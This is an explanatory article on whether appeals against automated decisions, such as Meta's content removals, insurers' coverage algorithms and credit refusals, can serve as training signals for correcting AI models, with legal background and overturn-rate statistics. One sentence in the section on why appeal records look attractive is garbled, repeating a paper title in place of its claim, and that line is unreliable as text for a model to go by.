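# Appeals against automated decisions as feedback for correcting AI models

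## What appeals are and how a model could learn from them

An automated decision is one that software makes about a particular case by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Platforms use such software to remove posts and close accounts, insurers to help decide when to stop paying for care, and public agencies to calculate benefits and debts. People who think a decision against them is wrong can often appeal by asking for a review, and reviewers reverse some of the decisions they examine. The record of an appeal contains the facts of the case, the software's decision and the reviewer's decision. Engineers build and test AI models with data in much the same form, so past appeals might help correct the systems that made the original decisions.

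### One removed post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram, which belongs to Facebook (now Meta), for the breast cancer awareness campaign "Pink October". It combined short descriptions in Portuguese with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook had trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to find nudity in photos, and it removed the post with no human involved. In its removal notice, the company cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, which banned nudity and did not list breast cancer awareness among the exceptions. Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied on Instagram, did list it, so the post had broken no rule.

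The user appealed, and Facebook left the removal in place. It is unclear whether a person reviewed the appeal, because the company had less review capacity during the pandemic. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body outside the company whose rulings on individual posts bind it. After the Board took the case, Facebook looked at the post again, called the removal an error and restored the post in early December, too late for the campaign. It also asked the Board to drop the case because nobody disagreed any longer. The Board refused and overturned the original decision on 28 January 2021 in a published ruling, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

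That ruling describes the picture, the rule, the user's statement, the company's explanation and the Board's reasons, but it includes no classifier score or version number. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that properly examining a contested decision requires the inputs, the "state of the world" at the time and, if the system keeps learning, the version that was in use.

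The Board and Meta disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Board wrote that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" on the image. Meta denied this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said that some users write "breast cancer" on forbidden images to get them past the filter, so it could not simply exempt the phrase. Its classifier learned from examples that human reviewers had confirmed as breaking or not breaking the rules, and breast cancer posts were very rare compared with forbidden nudity. Although the ruling settled the right answer for this post, it could not establish why the classifier had missed it, and the choice of repair depends on the cause.

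Meta promised to collect more training examples, and in July 2021 it deployed better detection of breast cancer context in text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period of 2023 the change sent to human review an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. This is evidence that the system's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show how many wrongful removals remained. In the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), Meta conceded that it had wrongly removed fifteen more awareness posts from late 2024. Six of them used drawings and five showed mastectomy scars with tattooed nipples, images rather unlike the one from Brazil. The Board had also asked in 2021 for a continuous audit of a representative sample of automated removals, a request it believes Meta never addressed.

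### The vocabulary of disputes and of training

The removal was an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, removes or restricts something for the person concerned. Contestation covers every formal challenge to a decision. In an appeal, the affected person asks someone to review a particular decision and change it. A complaint is broader and may be about delay or rude treatment without challenging the outcome. A lawsuit takes the dispute to court. A decision counts as overturned when the reviewer reverses all or part of it.

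Contesting a decision also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better answer next time, such as paying off a credit card before reapplying for a loan. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse takes the decision to be correct, while a person contesting it takes it to be incorrect. Only contesting a decision can show that the model's answer was wrong.

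A label is the answer that someone has recorded as correct for a case. Suppose the nudity classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a picture breaks the rule, and that it gave the Brazilian post 0.95. After the ruling, the label is 0. Training software measures the difference between the output and the label, then slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that this picture and others like it score lower. It does this over a great many examples, so a single post has little effect. If nobody had appealed, and Facebook had recorded the removal as the correct answer, the label would have been 1 and the same procedure would have pushed the score up.

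Any information that training uses to adjust a model in this way is a training signal. Labels are the simplest kind, but they suit language models less well because a request for advice or a summary seldom has one right answer. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how developers take a model that can already respond to prompts, have people or other models judge whether its responses fit a written policy, and train it to prefer the responses that do. Developers commonly use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human approval, and its scores then serve as the training signal for the first. An overturned decision could serve as a label for a classifier or as evidence for training a reward model that one answer deserved a higher score than another.

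### Why these records look attractive

Appeals come from real cases in which somebody had something to lose. *User Appeals*, a guide for platform moderators from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), calls them an incredibly valuable source of information. People who appeal usually believe sincerely that they broke no rule, and they care enough to make the effort, so their cases are more likely to involve mistakes, and ones that matter. The guide adds that this depends on the appeal form, because many people with little chance of success will appeal if it takes only one click.

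The affected person can also add facts. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT described such a dispute in reporting reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020 and went into a nursing home after surgery. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that predicted a 15-day stay. Payment stopped shortly after the 15 days, when she still could not put weight on the leg. A speech therapist then noted memory problems that made it unsafe for her to live alone. A federal judge later found that she was still "a safety risk" at the time of the denial and ordered payment in full.

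Millam's case is an imperfect training example. The therapist wrote the note after the denial, so a model that sees only the original file cannot learn to anticipate it. The judge also ruled on what the insurer owed, not on the length of stay the algorithm had predicted. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind a widely used tool of this kind, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. If that is right, the reversal corrects the people who followed the prediction and is only indirect evidence of whether the prediction was wrong.

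The third attraction is that somebody has ruled on the dispute. Most feedback used in training lacks this. A paid annotator typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025)

One paper compares annotators to judges, since both apply abstract principles to cases where the principles conflict, and objects that nobody scrutinises the annotators' discretion. Annotators have no stake in the answer and usually give no reasons, whereas a reviewer on appeal has to apply a rule when a party disputes how it was applied, and sometimes has to explain the result.

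A thumbs-down from a user carries even less information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has annotation guidelines that distinguish between two kinds of written reaction to chatbot answers: those that point out an error, a logical flaw or a safety problem, and those that express a taste, such as a wish for something shorter. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show which kind of reaction it is. An appeal at least includes a claim that the decision was wrong, which a reviewer can test.

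Reviewers make mistakes too. Millam lost appeals to the insurer and to an outside review organisation before winning on the third attempt. Anyone who recorded the outcome after the second review would have marked the denial as correct. TSPA warns that a review that repeats the original process with the same tools and little new information is likely to repeat the original error. Many everyday appeals work this way, and the Oversight Board's reasoned rulings are the exception.

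### Four uses of an appeal

The least ambitious use of an appeal is to correct the single case, which is what appeals are for. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The submitters disagreed about the nature of contestability but agreed that it should protect individuals. Restoring the Brazilian post gave the user that protection late and did not change the classifier.

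Several appeals together can reveal a pattern. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added a political cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software removed every copy it matched. Nearly all the users who appealed won. Their successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, yet a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. The appeals had already given Meta the information it needed to fix the error, which required deleting one entry and no training. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams would adopt. It pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching items after a few successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough, so that reviewers can look at the item again.

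A dispute may also expose a fault in the rule. After the breast cancer ruling, Facebook rewrote Instagram's guidelines to state the exception that its other rulebook already contained. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes routinely linking appeals to rule changes, through a duty to respond to substantial points and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. A rule change affects people who never appealed, so whoever makes it needs authority over the rule, not just the power to decide one case.

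Training a model on appeal outcomes is the most ambitious use of them, because the corrections then spread to cases no reviewer has seen, along with any mistakes in the labels. In its account of the breast cancer repair, Meta mentions additional training data and better text detection, but does not establish that overturned appeals themselves became labels. The appeal may only have shown engineers where to look for examples. Using appeals this way is less ambitious and requires less from the appeal record.

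### What the overturn rate leaves out

The main difficulty is that an organisation may want to know how often its adverse decisions are wrong, but its appeal files supply a different rate. For a decision drawn at random from all those a system makes, let D mean that it is adverse, E that it is an error, A that the person appealed, and O that a reviewer overturned it. The organisation wants P(E | D), the probability of E given D. If every appeal has received a ruling, the files supply P(O | A), the overturn rate.

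These quantities can lie far apart. Since people appeal only adverse decisions here, the error rate splits into two parts:

P(E | D) = P(E | A) × P(A | D) + P(E | D, not A) × P(not A | D)

The first part concerns people who appealed and the second those who did not. Appeal files contain nothing about P(E | D, not A), the error rate among uncontested decisions, and if few people appeal, that unknown quantity dominates the sum. People who appeal differ from those who stay silent, which is the problem of selection bias. Nor is the first part simply the overturn rate, because reviewers uphold some wrong decisions and reverse some right ones:

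P(O | A) = P(O | E, A) × P(E | A) + P(O | not E, A) × P(not E | A)

The audit that the Oversight Board requested in 2021 would have estimated P(E | D) directly by reviewing a representative sample of removals, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Fifteen restored posts cannot replace that audit, because they show that errors persisted but not how common they were. Errors in a person's favour fall outside D, and that person has no reason to appeal them.

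### In what sense this is an alignment question

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements. On this view, it matters who can object when a system applies a principle badly.

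*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes aiming for correctability rather than perfection, so that a system under human oversight can detect and repair its own misalignments over time. This relies on human monitors who can see what the system is doing and intervene effectively. Appeals let the people affected by a system's decisions do part of this monitoring. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) similarly describes contestable AI as systems that are open and responsive to dispute throughout their lifecycle. The alignment question is then whether the people a system affects can correct its behaviour as well as get decisions in their own cases reversed. In the Colombian case they could not, at least until the Board stepped in, because the software kept removing the cartoon even as users won appeal after appeal.

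Even a working appeals process considers only the objections that its rules allow. Facebook's nudity policy treated male and female nipples differently. A reviewer who may ask only whether the software followed that policy could restore every wrongly removed awareness post, but a classifier trained on those rulings would learn to treat male and female nipples differently as well as learning the exception for awareness posts.

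## Legal rights to contest automated decisions and the records they create

The contents of an appeal file depend largely on the law under which the person objected. Some laws require the decision-maker to state reasons, disclose evidence and let someone else change the result, while others require only a notice. An organisation with no legal duty can still run an appeals process, but it chooses what to record.

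### What administrative law asks of a decision

Administrative law governs how public authorities make decisions. Its best-known American ruling on contesting a decision is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which predates the software discussed here. New York City residents challenged the practice of stopping welfare payments before holding a full hearing, and the US Supreme Court held that constitutional due process entitled them to a hearing first. Officials had to give timely notice with reasons and let recipients present their case in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial person then had to decide based only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result.

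These duties protect the claimant and also make appeal records more useful for correcting a model. Stated reasons identify the rule and the facts behind a decision, so a reversal can be traced to an error in one of them. A person who sees the evidence can point out errors in it, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. An independent reviewer is less likely to repeat the original mistake. The meaning of a reversal also depends on the reviewer's powers. Courts that review agencies often set a decision aside and send it back, perhaps only because the agency gave no reasons. Recording such a ruling as "the claimant was entitled to the benefit" would be wrong, because the court did not decide that question.

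*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that automated agency decisions may leave courts with little or no record to review. It also cites a 2024 White House memorandum that required federal agencies to provide human consideration and remedies when AI contributes to adverse decisions. In April 2025, the White House replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which still tells agencies to offer human review and, where appropriate, an appeal for "high-impact" uses of AI.

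Full hearings cost money, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court set out how to decide when the government owes one. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, and offered a hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
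- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost, partly because disability decisions rest on written medical evidence, and the Court thought such decisions less prone to error than those that depend on a witness's honesty.

Lawyers sometimes write the test as an inequality. If e₀ is the error rate without the safeguard, e₁ the rate with it, L the loss from a wrong decision and C the cost of the safeguard per case, the government owes the safeguard when (e₀ − e₁) × L > C. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits a year, 6% of them wrongly, and prior hearings would cut this to 2%. The hearings would spare 400 people a loss of, say, $3,000 each, or $1.2 million. At $150 each, the hearings would cost $1.5 million, so the test would not require them. If the original error rate were 9%, they would prevent 700 wrong decisions and $2.1 million in losses, and the test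 would require them.

Judges don't calculate like this, and missing a rent payment can harm a family far more than the amount of the rent suggests. But applying the test does require the error rate among adverse decisions, P(E | D), and the parties in *Eldridge* had only reversals to argue from. The reversal rate was 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions and 3.3% overall. The Court gave such figures little weight on their own, noting that claimants could submit new evidence throughout, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misread the file.

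Due process binds only governments, and only when they take away liberty or property, including benefits a person already receives. In other cases, people depend on statutes, which differ considerably in what they cover and whether they require anyone to review the decision.

| Law | What triggers it | Who looks again | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A person at the organisation that decided | In force since 2018; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
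| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person at the organisation that decided | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | Nobody; the right is to an explanation | Formally applicable since August 2026; practical start unclear |
| EU Digital Services Act | Restriction of content or an account, or rejection of a report | Platform staff, then an outside body | In full application since February 2024 |
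| US credit notices | Refusal of credit, or certain other adverse changes | Nobody; credit bureaus recheck disputed data | In force |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | A human reviewer, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI statute | Consequential decision in which AI is a substantial factor | A person, where technically feasible | Start postponed to June 2026; replacement under debate that year |

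### Article 22 and the British rewrite

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

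The phrase "solely automated" leaves a loophole when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a woman whose loan application a lender then refused, and the agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to. The evidence needed to learn from such disputes may also be split between the two companies, since the agency has the score and its inputs and the lender has the record of the refusal.

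In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

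It is less settled how a company should handle the challenge itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, identified four possible readings of Article 22. A person could make a new decision without using the software, make one after considering both the software's output and the objections, or check the inputs and processing before the software decides again. The software could also decide again with nobody involved. They point out that a new decision made by a person is no longer solely automated, so the safeguards no longer apply to it.

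These readings would produce very different data. If a person decides the case afresh, their independent judgment could serve as a label. Rerunning the model only produces another output from the same model, and training on that output would add no information about whether the original decision was right. An organisation must normally respond to a request within a month and be able to demonstrate compliance, but the GDPR does not prescribe the contents of a contestation file, so the only surviving record may be a dated request and reply.

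Article 22 was still unchanged in late 2026. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to alter it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal to weaken the article. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

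Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Since June 2026 organisations must also accept complaints about their handling of personal data and acknowledge them within 30 days. These complaints create another dated record, though they need not be about whether a decision was right.

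### An explanation without a review

Unlike Article 22, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act still applies when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include certain uses in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right to have the decision reconsidered, so the resulting record may explain the decision in detail without establishing whether it was correct.

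It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying and operating Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore became applicable on 2 August 2026, the date *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for provisions that lawmakers had not postponed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply.

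The postponement also delays the duties to build high-risk systems so that they log events automatically and to keep those logs for at least six months. Someone who obtains an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore find that the organisation had no duty under the Act to keep the underlying log. Even after that date, the six-month minimum is shorter than many disputes.

### What platforms have to write down

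The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a usable dataset. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a user reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The company must state the facts it relied on, the law or contractual term it applied and whether it used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. If this rule had been in force and had covered the Brazilian user who posted about breast cancer, the company would have had to disclose the software's role.

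Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform usually pays its fees, but the ruling does not bind the platform. The platform's final action can therefore differ from the ruling, and a careful record would include both.

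People who report content can also use these routes. If a platform decides to leave a reported post up, the person who reported it can complain. Such complaints challenge decisions that favoured the person decided about, which is rare in appeal records. Because someone other than the author can object, a harmful post wrongly left online can reach a reviewer, but only if someone first noticed and reported it.

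Under Article 23, platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. After a warning, they must also suspend processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This limits abuse, but it also keeps any justified complaints these people make during the suspension out of the record.

Much of this information becomes public. Article 24 requires platforms to publish totals on out-of-court disputes and their outcomes, and to send their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to a European Commission database. The database describes the original restrictions, while complaint outcomes appear as totals in separate transparency reports, so a researcher can count both but cannot trace a particular post from removal to reinstatement. Small firms are largely exempt from the complaint and reporting duties, but not from Article 17.

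### American notices and appeals

American credit law is much older and mainly requires notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice when the refusal is based on a credit report. The consumer can then dispute an entry in the report, and the credit bureau must generally investigate within 30 days. The lender does not have to reconsider the application, so a successful dispute shows that an input was wrong but not whether the lender would have approved the corrected application. Lenders must keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months, so they could often find out by rerunning the decision.

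Health insurance gives people more rights to appeal. Members of most private US plans can appeal to the insurer. If the dispute is over medical judgment, they can then appeal to an outside organisation whose ruling binds the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older people, a plan that upholds its denial on appeal must forward the case to an independent reviewer. The patient doesn't have to request this second review, so it also covers people who would otherwise have given up.

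Colorado's 2024 statute required private companies to explain adverse decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, such as those about a job, a loan or housing. The company had to disclose the principal reasons and how the system contributed. It also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and there were proposals that year to replace the statute. The 2024 wording is useful as a design, but anyone relying on it should check the current code.

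California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses automated technology, without human involvement, for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice beforehand, explain the logic and outcome on request and let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who considers the person's information and has authority to change the decision. An appeal produces a ruling, whereas an opt-out removes the person from the system without providing any evidence of its accuracy. Since October 2025, separate California rules on employment discrimination have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.

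### Decisions that fall between the rules

These laws do not require records for many decisions, most often because a human is involved. If a case manager reads a predicted length of stay and then ends payment for a nursing home, the insurer can describe the prediction as guidance, as naviHealth does. The patient then has no automated decision to contest under Article 22, and the result is probably the same under California's test of human involvement. The patient can still file an ordinary insurance appeal, but the file may never mention the algorithm, in which case nobody could later connect a reversal to the prediction.

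A decision can legally count as automated even if an employee approved it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. California likewise counts human involvement only if the person can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. These tests depend on what the employee did, which outsiders can rarely see without a log.

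Other decisions are too small to qualify. A single poor answer from a chatbot seldom has a legal or similarly significant effect, and neither does a slightly worse position in search results. The total harm may be large even though no one person can meet the threshold. The Digital Services Act covers demotion only when a platform demotes content it considers illegal or against its terms, not when its ordinary ranking system places a post low. People therefore have no legal right to appeal most of the mistakes language models make.

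### How much must a person know to object?

Even when a right applies, a person needs information on which to base an objection, and researchers disagree about what that information should be. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the decision to be different. In their example, a loan was refused because the applicant earned £30,000, but would have been granted at £45,000. Such a statement reveals little about how the model works, is easy to produce and can help someone notice a wrong figure. They wrote that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a view since superseded by the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The court's suggestion of explaining how far different data would have changed the result is close to their proposal.

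*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that explanations of this kind are too weak to overturn a decision. It starts from a decision-maker's own standards. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 otherwise, let x be her true details, and let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with those details. A lender with threshold τ should approve when p(x) > τ; call this warranted decision d(x). The lender doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate, and its file may hold incorrect details x̃. Its actual decision is d̂(x̃). The paper then distinguishes four levels at which a decision may be open to challenge, from strongest to weakest:

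- **Normative contestability**: d̂(x̃) ≠ y. The lender refused someone who would have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability**: d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). The lender refused someone whose true details warranted approval under its own threshold.
- **Somewhere contestability**: the model makes an unwarranted decision for some possible applicant with similar details.
- **Somewhere inaccuracy**: the model's probability estimate is wrong for some such applicant, whether or not any decision changes.

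A decision can be right at one of the top two levels and wrong at the other. For example, if the threshold is a 0.8 probability of repayment and an applicant's true probability is 0.7, a refusal is warranted even if this applicant would have repaid.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant who earned £100 more, and suppose the two clearly deserve the same answer. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The explanation reaches the third level because it establishes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, though most models make errors somewhere. LIME, which estimates how each detail pushes the model's output up or down near a given case, reaches only the fourth. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment. That looks like a mistake, but correcting it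 might not change the decision.

The paper gives three grounds for reversing a decision. The first is a wrong detail whose correction changes the result. The second is relevant information that the model did not use, such as the therapist's note in Dolores Millam's case. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender retrains its model 20 times, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 7 versions approve an applicant while 13 refuse her. Only one answer is right for her details, so either the 7 or the 13 are wrong. If her recorded details are accurate, a version picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her.

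A bound of 0.35 is a good reason to review a decision, but a weaker reason to reverse one that most of the models support. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they ask only for the first. They define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information to use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Whether an organisation should be using the model at all is a separate question, which they call justification. Experts can answer that question from the model's overall track record, while someone contesting a mortgage refusal needs information about her own case.

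Counterfactuals do better on this lower standard. If a rejected applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote think he can demand that the decision be revoked, however well the model performs on average. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* deliberately sets discrimination aside and tests decisions against the decision-maker's own aims, so its levels don't cover this objection, and the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

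Even so, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as companies usually supply them. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and the company chooses which to disclose. Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because changing both a candidate's race and sex might change the model's decision even if changing either alone would not. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to test. And if a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, seeing the record would help her more than a counterfactual about her income. Huang and Grote suggest letting people query the model themselves, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of queries because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data.

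They acknowledge that their definition is limited because it assumes full automation and leaves out cases in which a person uses the model's advice. Article 22 does not cover those cases either. A broader definition would include them and challenges to the use of the system itself, but those challenges rarely end in a finding about one decision, so they seldom produce a label.

The most useful thing to record about a successful appeal is which kind of evidence won it. If the lender had the wrong income on file, the model may have been right about the data it received. If the applicant supplied a new fact, the model may have lacked a field for it. If retrained versions of the model disagree, that suggests a problem with the model itself. A file marked only "overturned" doesn't distinguish these cases, and none of the laws above expressly requires the reviewer to record the difference.

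### Whether anyone may train on the files

Even where people have a right to appeal, data protection law can limit an organisation's use of their appeals to train models. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected personal data for one purpose can generally reuse them only for a compatible one, unless the person consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what people would have expected, how the reuse could affect them, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards apply. A benefits office has a fair case for using past appeals to test the software that made the decisions, but a supplier would find it much harder to justify training a general-purpose language model on the same files.

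Appeal files are also unusually sensitive. People explain a missed deadline by describing an illness, or a debt by describing a divorce, and the GDPR gives extra protection to health data and several other categories. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows those who build or use AI systems to process data in these categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The Act previously allowed this only for high-risk systems. Article 4a could support checking whether overturned denials cluster among disabled applicants, but it would not obviously cover retraining to improve accuracy in general, and it does not require anyone to look for bias.

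A much broader permission is under negotiation. The member states' October 2026 text would treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing. noyb, an Austrian privacy group campaigning against the change, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could then use practically any personal data they hold without consent, and that the promised safeguards merely restate existing duties. This is the broadest reading of the text. Even on that reading, the change might help public agencies less than companies, because the GDPR does not currently let authorities rely on legitimate interests when performing their public tasks.

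California instead limits reuse through its record-keeping rules. Businesses must keep records of privacy requests for at least 24 months, but may use records kept under this requirement only to review and improve their compliance. If an appeal against an automated decision counts as a privacy request, the rules restrict using those records to train a model.

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but removing names does not always make an appeal anonymous. An appeal that describes a rare disease in a small town may still identify its author. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous either, since someone may be able to extract the data from it. Overturn rates by type of decision carry far less risk, and an organisation can use them to find a faulty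 rule without putting appeal letters into a training set.

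## Turning platform appeal outcomes into labels

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Many of these almost 50 million reversals do not record the right answer, which limits their use as training data, and it is hard to tell from the published totals which ones do.

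Large platforms now report complaint outcomes on a common EU template, beginning with the second half of 2025. Maynard totalled these reports in a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and counted 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms had wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of these cases (39%). The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

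Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act offers to a "self-graded error rate", but SHEIN's figure is hard to interpret that way. If a marketplace removes a toy because the seller never filed a safety certificate, then restores the listing once the seller files one, the case counts as a reversal even though the removal was correct. Amazon and Google Shopping also reversed their decisions in most of the complaints they resolved, so such cases may be common on marketplaces.

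Platforms also sort outcomes differently. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the same round of reports from eight social media platforms and found inconsistencies at every one. Only Pinterest reported any partial reversals, at 0.5%. The other seven probably changed parts of some decisions too, but filed those cases under another heading. The platforms also had an "omitted" category for complaints that ended without a decision, for instance because the user withdrew. *Report Appeals*, published by the blogging company Automattic, covers people who appealed against decisions on reports they had made to the company. Automattic rejected 2 of these appeals and classed the other 159 as invalid, so all 161 original decisions stood. The totals don't show whether anyone looked at the content again.

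Rates vary just as much within a platform. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the EU in the first half of that year and 786,000 restored posts, or about 35%. The rate was 12% for hateful conduct, 55% for nudity and 94% for cybersecurity. These percentages are approximate because some restored posts belong to complaints from earlier months. Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. This rate is much lower because its denominator is all automated actions, including the many that nobody contested. Meta treats it as a rough indicator of accuracy and warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

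### Three overturn rates from one year of decisions

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the Digital Services Act's certified out-of-court bodies. Its staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* divides 10,285 decisions into three groups:

- 1,193 in which staff reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision
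- 1,714 in which they reviewed the content and overturned it
- 7,378 default decisions, in which the Centre ruled for the user because the platform had supplied nothing to review

If every ruling for the user counts as an overturn, the overturn rate is (1,714 + 7,378) / 10,285 = 88%. Among only the cases that somebody reviewed, the rate is 1,714 / 2,907 = 59%. For account suspensions, the largest group of disputes, the rate among reviewed cases is 35%.

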